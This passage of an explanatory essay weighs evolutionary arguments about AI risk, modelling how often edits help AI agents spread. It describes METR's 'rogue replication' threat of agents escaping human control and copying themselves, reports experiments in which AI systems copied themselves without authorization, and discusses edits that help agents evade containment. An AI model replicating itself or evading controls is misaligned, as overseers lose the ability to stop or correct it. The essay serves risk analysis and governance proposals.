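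On this view, a high beneficial fraction isn't dangerous in itself. With more useful mutations, dog breeders would get closer to the dogs they want. Boudry notes that decades of selection for playing strength haven't made chess computers harder to control.

Müller and colleagues find the comparison with domestic animals less reassuring. Breeders have mostly selected animals for traits that don't affect human control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that people will probably select AI for cognitive capacity, which may erode that control. An edit could then count as beneficial under the breeder's selection criteria and also make the AI harder to stop.

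They also disagree about who selects. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that selection looks more like ecology than breeding because users, hobbyists and competitors can all copy and modify open models. Boudry replies that many breeders with different preferences are still breeders, and that their differences make it less likely that one dangerous type will take over. This reply is persuasive for ordinary products, but less so if many breeders reward the same trait, such as keeping users engaged.

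Boudry expects a drive for dominance to appear only if someone programs it or after thousands of generations of selection without human control. How much a lineage can adapt in a few thousand generations depends on *b*. In the example with 1,000 agents and one generation per day, 5,000 generations would produce hundreds of established improvements if *b* were 1%, although many would be lost to competition. If *b* were one in a million, the chance of even one established improvement would be about 5%.

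### Rogue replication

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, uses the term "rogue replication" for a threat in which AI agents operate without human control, obtain resources and copy themselves. This threat doesn't depend on the beneficial fraction, *b*. A population of identical agents can grow even when *b* is zero, as long as each agent makes more than one working copy on average before someone shuts it down.

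Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or without authorization. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce this ability. The experiments show that copying is possible, but not how often an edit would make the copies more successful.

The beneficial fraction matters most when countermeasures are working. Suppose 1,000 unauthorized agents each leave an average of 0.9 copies per day, so their number shrinks. Over the whole decline, the population will accumulate about 10,000 agent-days and, at 0.1 edits per agent per day, 1,000 edits. An edit that raises copying by 5% won't save the population, because 0.9 × 1.05 is still below 1. An edit that raises it by 20% gives an average of 1.08 copies, and its line has about a 14% chance of surviving.

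| Share of edits that raise copying by 20% | Chance that the population recovers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 76% |
| 0.1% | 13% |
| One in a million | 0.014% |

Countermeasures can also change which edits are beneficial. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare imperfect containment to antibiotics, which favor resistant bacteria. An edit that helps an AI evade a particular control is neutral until someone introduces that control. Boudry accepts this point but expects defenders to adapt too, in an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. The outcome would then depend on how quickly each side finds improvements, and a low beneficial fraction would favor the defenders.

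Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of everything an agent can pass on. They would also prohibit agents from deploying themselves without supervision. Records that included failed edits could be used to estimate *b* for authorized agents.

Limits on copying and editing also work without an estimate of the beneficial fraction *b*, but their effect depends on *b*. Halving the number of agents or the rate of edits halves the speed of adaptation when improvements are rare, but slows it much less when improvements are common enough to compete with each other.
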